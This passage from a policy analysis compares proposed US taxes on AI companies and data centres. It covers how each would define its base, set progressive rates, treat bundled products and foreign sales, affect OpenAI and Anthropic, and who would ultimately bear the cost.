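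Senator Mark Warner's bill and Wyden's white paper would instead end an existing tax break for new data centres called expensing, which lets companies subtract the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year they buy it. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. The bill would not need to define AI revenue, but it would have little immediate effect on companies with no taxable profit.

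The table summarises the six new taxes.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who files | What is easy to check | How a company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Token value or AI revenue, whichever yields more tax | Developers and sellers of large models; some users of free models | Usage logs and invoices | Claim a low value for tokens and for the AI part of a bundle |
| Sanders | AI receipts above $200 million; payment is a 50% stake in new stock | AI, data-centre, chip and robotics companies | Number of shares | Stay below $200 million or sell models below the training threshold |
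| Wyden | Receipts of US data centres, with a cost-based minimum for the largest | Data-centre operators | Rental contracts and equipment costs | Use data centres abroad |
| Salinas | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Presumably operators of sites above 1 megawatt | Electricity meters | Use data centres abroad |
| Warren | Data-centre energy, with larger sites paying more | Not specified | Electricity meters | Divide large sites into small ones |
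| Kelly | Digital advertising revenue, units of AI data and excess profits | Largest technology companies | Advertising revenue | Compress data or shift profits |

### All revenue or only AI revenue

If Schatz keeps revenue as the tax base, his drafters will have to decide whether to tax everything an AI company sells or only its AI products. At a 3% rate, a technology group with $300 billion in sales, including $10 billion from AI, would owe $9 billion on all its revenue or $300 million on its AI revenue alone.

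Taxing everything a corporate group does avoids arguments about which of its products are AI. But if the group also runs an online shop, the AI tax would apply to that shop too, even though it may compete with shops whose owners sell no AI. The group could respond by moving its AI business into a separate company, unless the law treated related companies as one.

Sanders's bill would break up mixed businesses. Within 90 days, a covered company would have to separate its AI business completely from everything else it does, with no shared directors, loans or joint ventures. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, presents this as part of how the bill isolates the activity it taxes. The separation would make an AI company's accounts much easier to read, but breaking up some of the world's largest companies is a drastic way to administer a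 tax of a few per cent.

Taxing only AI revenue is more sensible, but the law then needs a rule for products that mix AI with other things. An office suite shows the difficulty. Suppose a company charges $30 a month for a word processor, file storage and an AI assistant, which runs on the company's own model in its own data centres. It also sells the suite without the assistant for $22 and the assistant alone for $16. There are at least four ways to decide how much of the $30 is AI revenue:

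- The whole $30 counts, because the product contains AI.
- The company divides the price in proportion to the separate prices. The assistant is $16 of a combined $38, or 42%, so $12.63 counts.
- Only the extra $8 that customers pay to add the assistant counts.
- The company chooses its own figure and puts $2 on the invoice.

At Casar's starting rate of 3%, the monthly tax would be 90 cents, 38 cents, 24 cents or 6 cents. PolicyRisk's summary of his bill mentions no rule for choosing among these amounts.

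Casar's token calculation would limit the damage from a bad choice. If a typical subscriber used tokens worth $4 a month, 2% of their value would be 8 cents, so a company that put $2 on the invoice would owe 8 cents instead of 6. The double calculation therefore helps as much against bundling as against redefined tokens.

The split would not affect Wyden's tax. Suppose the data centres cost $4 a month per subscriber to run, including a share of the buildings and equipment, and the rules added a 25% margin. The minimum receipts would be $5, and at an assumed rate of 2% the tax would be 10 cents. The tax would apply to the computing for the word processor and file storage as well as the assistant. If the company were too small for the minimum to apply, it might have no data-centre receipts to report and so owe nothing.

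Under Salinas's bill, the tax would depend only on electricity use. If each subscriber's use took 2 kilowatt-hours a month, the tax would be 2 cents a month for each subscriber. The table gives the annual tax for 10 million subscribers.

| Base | Amount subject to tax per month | Tax per month | Tax per year, 10 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, whole price | $30 | 90 cents | $108 million |
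| Casar, proportional split | $12.63 | 38 cents | $45.5 million |
| Casar, extra price only | $8 | 24 cents | $28.8 million |
| Casar, $2 on the invoice | $4 of tokens | 8 cents | $9.6 million |
| Wyden, cost-based minimum | $5 | 10 cents | $12 million |
| Salinas, electricity | 2 kilowatt-hours | 2 cents | $2.4 million |

The proportional split is probably the best starting point for Schatz. US accounting rules already require companies to divide the revenue from a bundle in roughly this way, so auditors know how to check it. But a company could stop selling the assistant on its own, or cut its separate price to almost nothing. So the law would also need a minimum, based on either the value of the tokens or the cost of running the assistant plus a margin.

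Free products that carry advertising are even harder to tax. A search engine might show an AI-written answer above ordinary links and sell advertisements beside both, with no separate price for either part. The drafters could tax advertisements only when they appear inside a chatbot. That rule would be clear, but it would give search companies a reason to keep AI answers and ordinary links on one page. Kelly's separate tax on digital advertising avoids that problem because it covers advertisements whether or not AI wrote the page.

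### Related companies and free models

A company can also reduce its reported revenue by selling to a related company at a low price. Suppose a developer charges its parent company $1 million for AI services that would cost an outside customer $100 million. A 3% tax would be $30,000 instead of $3 million. Casar's bill adds related-party transactions to the revenue calculation, and Wyden's staff use the cost-based minimum.

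Schatz's drafters would need a similar rule, preferably one that did not depend only on majority ownership. Wyden's white paper describes a cloud company that controls a data centre in practice without owning any of it, because it promised before construction to rent every server there for many years. The staff would apply the minimum to guarantees and financing arrangements that amount to control.

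A bank that built a model for its own staff would make no sale, even to a related company, so a tax based only on revenue would not cover it. A tax on token value might cover it, and a tax on electricity would if the bank had a large enough data centre. Schatz could reasonably exempt small internal systems, as Wyden proposes for IT departments, because finding and valuing them could cost more than the tax would raise.

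Open-weight models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their developers let anyone download the trained model, often for free, so there may be no revenue to tax. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys such a model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

This closes a gap but brings back the problem of proving why jobs disappeared. If the insurer with the claims clerks ran a free model on its own computers, it could avoid Casar's tax by blaming its layoffs on the fall in claims.

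A simpler rule would tax companies that charge customers for running open-weight models the same way as companies that sell access to their own models. Businesses that ran free models on their own machines would still avoid the tax. They would have to buy or rent the computers and hire people to maintain them, so if the tax were a few per cent, many would probably not do this just to avoid it.

### US sales or worldwide sales

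The last choice is geographical. Schatz could tax AI companies based in the United States on everything they sell, tax work done in American data centres, or tax sales to American customers.

Taxing American companies on their worldwide sales would put them at a disadvantage abroad. An American developer would owe tax on a sale to a German manufacturer, but a French rival would not. Taxing data centres in America would give companies a reason to serve the same customers from Canada. Wyden's staff acknowledge that foreign sites need further thought, although they expect America's lead in data centres and other barriers to limit moves abroad. They have already decided to tax data centres in space that serve US customers.

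The Tax Foundation makes a related criticism of the Warner and Wyden plans to end expensing. Its analysts warn that the plans leave out investment outside the United States and could drive data centres overseas, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

A tax can instead be based on where a company's customers are, as digital services taxes are. These apply to the revenue that large internet companies earn from particular online services. Britain's, which began in April 2020, covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so the government did not have to define a "technology company". A group owes the tax only if it earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from those services and more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million of revenue from British users is exempt.

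The worldwide threshold exempts small companies, and the British one exempts large companies that barely operate in Britain. Both apply to the whole group, so it can't get under them by dividing into subsidiaries. Because the first £25 million is exempt even for large groups, the tax also starts more gradually than Sanders's, which has a cliff. The *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*, a federal bill that PolicyRisk summarises, would similarly tax digital advertising at 50% only on US receipts above $2.5 billion. A company with $2.6 billion in receipts would owe $50 million, rather than the $1.3 billion it would owe if all of them were taxed.

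Maryland's progressive tax on digital advertising sets each company's rate by its worldwide revenue, then applies that rate only to advertising revenue from Maryland. Schatz could tax AI revenue from the United States the same way, so that a large foreign company with modest American sales would not be taxed at a small firm's rate.

These taxes assign a sale to the user's location, not the seller's. The Pennsylvania House passed a digital advertising tax by 139 votes to 63. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *First-ever digital advertising tax in PA passes state House* says companies could not avoid the tax by relocating, because it depends on where people view the advertisements. France, under its 2019 law, estimates a service's domestic revenue from the share of its users who are in France. If an AI company had $4 billion in worldwide revenue and 40% of its users were in the United States, that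 method would assign $1.6 billion to the United States. But American users might pay more per person than others, so actual bills would be a more accurate measure of subscription revenue.

Large business customers could still make their AI use appear to be outside the United States. A Texas insurer, for example, might sign its AI contract through an Irish subsidiary. The drafters could prevent this by counting the employees who use the system in the United States, wherever the contract was signed. That would not work for an AI agent that handles claims overnight with no employee logged in. For such systems, the tax could instead be based on which part of the business receives the work, so work on Texas policyholders' claims would count as American.

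The AI Daily Brief reports a complaint that taxing providers would push American businesses towards foreign ones. A tax on American sales also answers part of this complaint, because a foreign provider would owe the same tax on the same sale. It would be harder to collect the tax from a foreign provider with no office or property in the United States.

Two of the rival plans contain rules that could help. Sanders would require businesses with large AI purchases to report the amounts and the sellers' names to the tax authorities. Wyden's staff would make American customers of untaxed space data centres withhold the tax from their payments. If Schatz extended both rules to foreign AI companies, the Texas insurer would report what it paid, withhold the tax and send it to the Treasury. Someone paying $20 a month for a foreign chatbot could hardly do that, so the government would have to rely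 on app stores or card companies for consumer subscriptions, or accept some lost revenue.

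## Setting the rate and working out the bill

Schatz's office told Axios that the AI tax would be progressive and non-deductible but gave no rates or thresholds. A progressive tax might, for example, charge a company nothing on its first $1 billion of annual AI revenue, 2% on revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 4% on everything above that.

A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe nothing on the first $1 billion, $180 million on the next $9 billion and $1.6 billion on the last $40 billion. Its total bill would be $1.78 billion, or 3.56% of its revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue would owe $80 million, or 1.6%.

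### Designing the brackets

This schedule is marginal, so each rate applies only to the revenue inside its own bracket, as with federal income tax. The drafters could instead apply a single rate to all of a company's revenue, based on the company's size. That would be simpler to explain, but a company's tax bill would jump at every threshold.

With the same rates, a company with exactly $10 billion of revenue would owe 2% of the total, or $200 million. A company with $10.01 billion would owe 4% of the total, or $400.4 million. The last $10 million of sales would add about $200 million to the bill. If the company made a 20% profit on its sales before the excise, it would have to grow past $11.25 billion to earn more after the excise than it did at $10 billion. Between those two revenue levels, it would do better to turn customers away or delay their invoices until January. Under the marginal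 schedule, the same $10 million of sales would add only $400,000.

Maryland's digital advertising tax has these cliffs. When a company's worldwide revenue passes $15 billion, the rate on all its Maryland advertising revenue jumps from 7.5% to 10%. Schatz could base the rate on worldwide revenue, as Maryland does, but avoid such jumps by charging the average rate from a marginal schedule. A company with $50 billion of worldwide revenue, two-thirds of it American, would pay 3.56% on the American $33.3 billion, or about $1.19 billion.

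Any progressive schedule gives companies a reason to split up. If the $50 billion company became five companies with $10 billion each, they would owe $180 million apiece, or $900 million in total, and save $880 million. Fifty companies with $1 billion each would owe nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to combine the revenue of companies under common control before applying the brackets, as Sanders's bill does for its $200 million threshold.

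The schedule would also discourage mergers. Two independent companies with $10 billion each would owe $360 million between them, but $580 million if they merged. Schatz may welcome that, since he objects to AI's benefits going only to those at the top.

The bill should also specify how to count sales through independent partners, which a rule on common control would not settle. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic includes these partner sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company passes $80 to the developer.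 At 4%, the developer would owe $4 if taxed on the full price and $3.20 if taxed on its share. Unless the bill sets one method, companies will choose the one with the lower tax. Using the full price is probably better because it appears on the customer's invoice, as long as the cloud company does not also owe tax on its $20.

Exempting small companies would cost the government very little. In the $50 billion example, 90% of the tax comes from the top bracket, and exempting the first $1 billion saves the company only $20 million. The top rate and the revenue at which it starts therefore affect the budget far more than the lower brackets do.

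The drafters would also have to decide whether to raise the thresholds over time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $5.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $68 billion a year later. Under the illustrative schedule, its average tax rate would have risen from about 1.6% to 3.7%. Tying the thresholds to ordinary inflation would have made little difference to that increase.

### What it costs to lose the deduction

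To compare a non-deductible excise with a deductible one, let R be a company's revenue and m its profit margin before either tax, so its profit is mR. Let t be the average excise rate and c the corporate income tax rate.

If the excise is non-deductible, the company pays corporate tax on its whole profit and then pays the excise as well. Its profit after both taxes is:

mR(1 − c) − tR

If the excise is deductible, the company subtracts it first and pays corporate tax on what remains:

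(m − t)R(1 − c)

The second amount is larger by ctR, the corporate tax that the deduction saves. For the company with $50 billion of revenue, that is 21% of $1.78 billion, or about $374 million. The table shows the results at two profit margins and for a company that loses 20 cents on every dollar of sales.

| Company with $50 billion of revenue | 10% margin | 20% margin | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
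| Profit before both taxes | $5.00 billion | $10.00 billion | −$10.00 billion |
| Excise | $1.78 billion | $1.78 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Corporate tax if the excise is non-deductible | $1.05 billion | $2.10 billion | $0 |
| Profit after both taxes, non-deductible | $2.17 billion | $6.12 billion | −$11.78 billion |
| Profit after both taxes, deductible | $2.54 billion | $6.49 billion | −$11.78 billion |

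The excise takes t/m of the profit before tax, which is 35.6% at a 10% margin and 17.8% at a 20% margin, before any corporate tax. If the company can't deduct the excise from its taxable profit, the two taxes together can exceed the whole profit at very thin margins. At a 4% margin, the company would earn $2 billion and owe $1.78 billion in excise and $420 million in corporate tax, leaving it $200 million short. With a deduction, it would keep about $174 million.

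A loss-making company that cannot deduct the excise pays no extra income tax at first, but it may pay more later. Federal law lets companies carry losses forward and use them to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. A deductible excise would add $1.78 billion to those losses and could eventually save the company $374 million. If the saving were ten years away, it would be worth only about $170 million today at an interest rate of 8%.

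Making the tax non-deductible therefore burdens profitable companies more than those still losing money. A deductible excise averaging about 4.5% would take the same net amount from profitable companies. But the loss-making company would then owe $2.25 billion instead of $1.78 billion, and would have no corporate tax for the deduction to reduce. If Schatz wants to tax revenue without straining unprofitable developers too much, a lower non-deductible rate is the better choice.

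### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two largest independent developers have very different accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives OpenAI's results for the first quarter of 2026, and Dina gives those for the next two. Anthropic's results come from its stock market filing, which Rijo (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

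| 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating loss | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion, adjusted | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion, adjusted | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as pay in shares, so OpenAI's three quarters may not be strictly comparable.

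If each company's fourth quarter only matched its third, OpenAI would have $32.4 billion of revenue for the year and Anthropic $50.2 billion. Under the illustrative schedule, OpenAI would owe about $1.08 billion, roughly a tenth of its adjusted loss in the third quarter alone. Anthropic would owe about $1.79 billion, nearly doubling its operating loss for the year, which would be about $1.83 billion without the tax.

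Both companies could pay the tax. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, according to The Decoder. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. A smaller developer with thin margins and no large reserves would have more trouble paying, which is a good reason to exempt the first $1 billion.

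OpenAI could owe little corporate tax for years after it becomes profitable. RTTNews reports operating losses of $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's tax losses were similar, and it then earned $5 billion a year, it could subtract $4 billion of old losses each year. The 2024 and 2025 losses would last more than seven years, and the 2026 losses would last longer. For most of that time, deducting the excise would save OpenAI little.

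Anthropic's third quarter also shows how much profit depends on the measure used. The company reported an operating loss of $567 million, which included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which also leaves out pay in shares, was 15%. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of which Nolan attributes to an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. None of these figures is its taxable profit, which is calculated under separate rules. Its revenue was $17 billion whichever profit measure is used.

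### Companies with low margins

The main economic objection to a tax on revenue concerns low-margin companies. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* that such a tax applies regardless of whether a company can pay it. Michel is criticising Wyden's data-centre tax, but the reasoning also applies to Schatz's plan.

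Michel uses a model data centre from the Tax Foundation that has $220 million of revenue and a 15% margin, so it earns $33 million before tax. A 3% tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its profit. That would raise its total taxes from 24% of profit to 44% in Charlotte, North Carolina, and from 80% to 100% in Santa Clara County, California. At a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed 100% of profit in four of the 12 places in the model.

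The totals near 100% do not apply directly to Schatz's tax, because most of the existing burden in the model comes from taxes on property and electricity, which a developer that rents its computers does not pay itself. The effect of thin margins still applies. Lautz and colleagues note that a 4% gross receipts tax can equal 40% or 200% of net income, which corresponds to margins of 10% and 2%.

A tax on revenue can also stop projects that a tax on profit would not. Suppose an AI service would cost $97 million to run and bring in $100 million. A 21% tax on the $3 million profit would leave $2.37 million, so the service would still be worth running. A 4% tax on revenue would turn the profit into a $1 million loss.

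Progressive brackets reduce the problem but do not remove it, because they depend on size rather than profitability. Under the illustrative schedule, a $50 billion company with a 30% margin would pay about 12% of its profit, while a $5 billion company with a 5% margin would pay 32%. The smaller company would owe 71% of its profit if it faced the larger company's average rate.

Supporters can reply that AI companies may report little profit for years, and so owe little income tax. Internal documents reported by Fortune (2025) show that OpenAI expected its 2028 operating losses to equal about three-quarters of that year's revenue. But such forecasts can be badly wrong. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, according to the same article, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

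Michel answers that the existing system will tax the gains if the investments succeed, first as corporate profits and then when investors sell their shares. That is a strong argument if the aim is to raise money over several decades with the least economic harm. But those taxes would come too late to fund a stipend for someone who loses a job in 2028. Schatz's plan needs money early, so a low tax on revenue is defensible despite the damage it does to low-margin businesses.

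Special relief for companies with low margins would be hard to fit into the plan. Britain's 2% digital services tax lets them choose a different calculation, under which a loss-making service owes nothing. The same rule in Schatz's bill could exempt both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

The excise could also be a minimum tax, so that a company would pay the excise or its corporate income tax, whichever was larger. The $50 billion company would pay $1.78 billion at a 10% margin or when losing money. At a 20% margin it would pay only its $2.1 billion of corporate tax. This would spare profitable companies from paying both taxes, but the retraining programme would lose its dedicated money as the industry became profitable, unless Congress assigned it part of the corporate tax.

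### How other American excises work

Companies can usually deduct excise taxes as a cost of doing business, but Congress has made exceptions. The best known is the 1% tax on share buybacks, which took effect in 2023. Listed companies pay it on the value of the shares they buy back, minus the value of any new shares they issue. A company that bought back $10 billion and issued $2 billion would owe 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million. It could not deduct that $80 million, which would otherwise reduce its income tax by $16.8 million.

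The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest considering a higher buyback tax alongside Wyden's data-centre tax. The buyback tax is a useful precedent for denying the deduction, but not much of one for taxing companies that lose money. Companies choose whether to buy back shares, usually when they have cash to spare. They can avoid the tax by paying dividends instead, whereas an AI company could avoid Schatz's tax only by selling less AI or finding a gap in the definitions.

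| Federal charge | What it applies to | Amount | Deductible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share buybacks, since 2023 | Shares bought back, minus shares issued | 1% | No |
| Branded drug fee, since 2011 | Brand-name drug sales to government programmes | $2.8 billion a year from the whole industry | No |
| Medical device tax, 2013–2015 | Sales of medical devices | 2.3% | Yes |
| Gasoline tax | Gallons of fuel | 18.4 cents a gallon | Yes |

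The drug fee most closely matches Schatz's description because it is a non-deductible charge on one industry's sales that falls more heavily on larger sellers. The calculation excludes a company's first $5 million of sales, then includes 10% of the next $120 million and rising shares of sales beyond that, up to 100% of sales above $400 million. The Internal Revenue Service then divides a fixed total fee among the companies in proportion to their counted sales.

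Schatz could use the same method to give the programme a predictable budget. Suppose Congress wanted $3 billion a year, only OpenAI and Anthropic were liable, and the first $1 billion of each company's revenue did not count. On their estimated 2026 revenues, Anthropic would owe about $1.83 billion and OpenAI $1.17 billion. If both companies' sales fell by half, they would still owe $3 billion between them, and if one left the market, the other would owe all of it. Under a fixed rate, the programme would lose income in both cases.

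The medical device tax shows that an industry tax may not last long. Like Schatz's, it applied to sales whether or not the seller made a profit. Congress suspended it after three years and repealed it in 2019.

### How much the tax might raise

With the illustrative schedule, a plausible range for total receipts is about $2 billion to $12 billion a year. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues for the fourth quarter of 2026 match those for the third.
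- Two-thirds of every company's AI revenue comes from the United States. The Chinese brief gives roughly that share for Anthropic in 2025, and applying it to the others is a guess.
- In the larger cases, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues double from their 2026 levels. Five other companies together earn as much from AI as those two, in equal amounts.
- When the tax covers only American sales, the brackets apply to American revenue alone.
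- No sale counts twice, and no company changes its prices, loses customers or avoids the tax.

| Companies and year | American sales only | Worldwide sales |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | $1.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Seven companies, after revenues double | $7.3 billion | $11.7 billion |

The assumption about the five other companies is the weakest. Google, Microsoft and other large groups sell AI together with search, office software and cloud computing, so their taxable revenue would depend on the rules for bundles. The number of companies matters less. If one company earned all the revenue assigned to the five, the worldwide total would rise from $11.7 billion to about $12.6 billion, because the lower rates would apply only once.

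It is plausible to assume that revenue will double, since OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier. But falling prices could slow growth. Nolan reports that lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. At the top rate of 4%, the tax on that amount would be $24 million for the quarter.

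Higher rates would raise the totals in proportion, as long as companies and customers did not change their behavior. Doubling both rates would bring in $3.6 billion to $23.4 billion across the four cases. It would also double the share of profit that the tax takes, so the $50 billion company with a 10% margin would owe 71% of its profit in excise tax before paying any corporate tax.

In the smallest case, Anthropic alone would supply more than 60% of the money. The Tax Foundation notes that excise taxes tend to be a small and volatile source of revenue, and one that relied on two fast-growing companies could be especially unstable. Trainees would need stipends for a full year even if sales fell after one quarter, so the bill should let the programme build up a reserve in good years. Otherwise, a price war between two developers could leave the programme unable to pay people already enrolled.

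## Predicting who pays and whether automation slows

The law can require an AI company to send in the tax, but it cannot control who bears the burden, which economists call the tax's incidence. The company might accept a lower profit, hold down its staff's pay or raise its prices. If it raises prices, its business customers face the same choices. Suppose the company recovers 80 cents of each dollar of tax from businesses, and those businesses recover 60 cents from their own customers. The AI company's shareholders and staff would bear 20 cents, the businesses 20 cents and their customers 60 cents.

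The share of the tax that the AI company recovers through higher prices, 80% here, is called the pass-through. It also determines how far the tax slows automation. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares the worker's cost with the price of the AI system, so any part of the tax that the AI company absorbs doesn't affect that decision.

### What decides the pass-through

The side of a market that responds less to price usually bears more of a tax. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is S / (S + D). S is the percentage by which sellers change the amount they offer when the price changes by 1%, and D is the same measure for buyers. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. If S and D are both 3, buyers bear half.

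Competition also affects how much of the tax companies pass on to customers. Companies that compete until their prices barely cover their costs have no profit to absorb the tax, so they pass on all of it. A monopolist may pass on less because it can absorb some of the tax from its profit.

The market for AI models has become more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) identifies May 2024 as when competition, including a price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek, began to drive prices down faster. This competition suggests that developers would pass most of a tax on to customers in the long run. But the largest developers have been losing money, and a company already selling at a loss to win customers might absorb a small tax for a while.

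The progressive brackets in Schatz's design would leave small developers with little or no tax to recover through higher prices. If customers thought the small developers' models were good substitutes, a large developer would have to absorb more of its own tax.

Without a deduction, a profitable company would have to raise its price more to keep the same profit per sale. At a 4% top rate, it would have to raise a $100 price to $104.17 if it could deduct the tax, and to about $105.33 if it could not, because it would owe corporate income tax on the extra revenue without being able to subtract the excise. A loss-making rival would still need only $104.17, which might stop the profitable company from charging the full $105.33.

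Customers seem willing to pay. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and found that overall demand responds little to price. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and software developers move quickly to cheap models. This is only a rough guide to the effect of a tax, since customers can switch models more easily than they can avoid a price rise on all of them.

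Staff would probably bear part of any tax the company absorbed. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, cite an estimate that workers bear 35% of American corporate taxes. At that share, staff would bear 7 of the 20 cents in the first example and shareholders 13. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so employers may have less room to cut their pay.

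### What digital services taxes did to prices

The closest evidence comes from Europe's digital services taxes, which have rates of 2% or 3%. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) studies the fees Amazon charges other sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods. It compares four countries that introduced such a tax with Germany, which did not.

Amazon's fees rose by more than the tax in Britain and by about the full amount in France and Spain. In Italy, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2025 version of the study estimated that Amazon passed on about half the tax on average, but the 2026 version reports that Amazon raised fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries.

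The researchers then compared the prices of identical products sold by outside sellers, whose fees were subject to the tax, and by Amazon itself, whose direct sales were not. Outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6%. In Britain, France and Spain, shoppers paid between 1.1 and 2.7 times the tax Amazon owed. Rounding, changes in other Amazon fees and sellers' pricing strategies may explain why prices rose by more than the tax.

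Book prices make it more likely that the tax caused the price increases. France and Spain restrict price changes on new books, and the researchers found no increase for books there, although other products became more expensive. In Britain, which has no such rule, book prices rose much like other prices.

Before France introduced its tax, an economic assessment that the Tax Foundation cites predicted that consumers would bear 55% of it, online sellers 40% and digital companies 5%. The figure for digital companies was roughly right, but sellers seem to have passed on more of the tax than predicted.

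Michel writes in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse* that Google adds surcharges that closely match each country's tax rate and Apple raised app prices, while Facebook held off. Michel suspects that Facebook wanted political goodwill.

AI customers would therefore probably pay most of Schatz's tax, though perhaps not all. Unlike shops that depend on Amazon for buyers and can't easily leave, businesses can often switch between AI models, so one developer would find it harder to raise prices alone. Raising them would be much easier if all its main rivals owed the same tax.

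### How the tax builds up along a supply chain

A tax on revenue can raise final prices by more than its own rate when it applies at each step of a supply chain, such as the one from chip maker to software firm. The Oregon Legislature illustrated this with a 0.5% tax on a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a shop. The manufacturer's sales rise from $50 million to $50.4 million, the wholesaler's from $80 million to $80.8 million and the shop's from $150 million to $151.5 million. The customer pays 1% more, which is twice the tax rate.

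That example assumes every business passes on its costs. A study by the economist Andre Barbe, summarised by the Multistate Tax Commission (2013), estimated that a gross receipts tax would raise prices by 0.5% on average. Both figures are calculations, so they are weaker evidence than the prices Langenmayr and Muddasani observed.

Governments have often abandoned such taxes. Many American states adopted them during the Great Depression, but only four kept theirs into the 1980s, according to the Tax Foundation. European countries replaced theirs with value-added taxes, which let each business recover the tax it paid on its purchases.

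Even if AI companies could deduct the taxed services they resell, the higher price could still spread through businesses outside the AI industry, but its effect on most products would be small. If AI made up 2% of an insurer's costs and its price rose by 4.2%, the insurer would need about 83 cents more on a $1,000 premium.

Those small increases could still fall more heavily on people with low incomes, who spend a larger share of what they earn. In Schatz's plan, "progressive" describes the tax rates for companies. It doesn't mean that the tax would cost rich people a larger share of their incomes.

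### The case against taxing business inputs

The traditional case against using a tax to slow automation comes from a 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who argued that governments should avoid taxing the things businesses use to make other things.

Suppose a claims clerk costs an insurer $69,000 a year, and an AI system that does the same work costs $67,000. A 4% tax, fully passed on, would raise the system's price to about $69,800, so the insurer would keep the clerk. If the original prices reflected the real cost to the economy, the tax would waste $2,000 a year. It would also raise no revenue here, because the insurer would not buy the system.

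Diamond and Mirrlees would let the insurer use the cheaper method, then use taxes on income and consumption to help the people who lost out. Their result depends on the government having enough other taxes to change every relative price, such as by taxing clerks and programmers at different rates even when they earn the same amount. Real income taxes don't work that way, and the best-known arguments for taxing robots are based on this limitation.

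### When a small robot tax makes sense

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine ones, whom robots can replace, and non-routine ones, whom robots make more productive. It assumes that the government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are.

Suppose the government offers a generous payment to anyone earning $40,000, hoping to help routine workers. A highly paid engineer might cut back to two days a week, earn $40,000, and claim the payment too. The risk of losing the engineer's work and taxes limits how large the payment can be. A robot tax narrows the gap between the engineer's hourly pay and the routine worker's, so the engineer has less reason to cut back. The government can then give routine workers more.

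In their model, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The decline depends on the assumption that people choose their skills before they start work and cannot change them later. Once the routine workers who chose their skills before the tax began have retired, the government does better to leave robots untaxed and preserve young people's incentive to learn non-routine skills.

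Schatz would spend the money on retraining, but this argument for the tax is strongest when workers can't retrain. If his programme worked well, the case for slowing automation would weaken, although the programme would still need funding.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) also assumes that the income tax cannot distinguish between types of worker. It uses estimates of how robots affect wages at different points in the income distribution, rather than modelling particular jobs. If robots widen the gap between high and low wages, a tax on them can narrow that gap before the income tax applies.

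Their April 2022 draft put the efficient tax at 3.78% to 6.42% of a robot's value, but the published range was lower, at 1% to 3.7% (Dizikes, 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). The efficient tax could fall further as robots spread, because each additional robot may have less effect on wages. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

An AI excise of 2% to 4% would be similar in size, but it may not be the right rate because Costinot and Werning based their estimates on how industrial robots affected American wages. AI can replace well-paid office workers, so its effect on inequality could be quite different, and taxing it might protect people who already earn more than average.

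*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) addresses that difference. In its model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones. The result depends on how attractive manual work has become to them, as well as on how many tasks AI can do.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different argument, that when one firm replaces workers, they have less money to spend at every firm. Suppose automating a task costs ten equally sized firms $10 of sales in total. The firm that automates loses only $1, so it ignores the other $9 when deciding whether to automate. A $9 tax would make it take the whole loss into account. This assumes that nothing else replaces the workers' spending, such as new jobs or spending by the owners of AI companies. The government would also have to observe how much each firm automates, and a tax on AI companies'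 revenue would not be based on that amount.

### Which taxes suit an economy with far more AI

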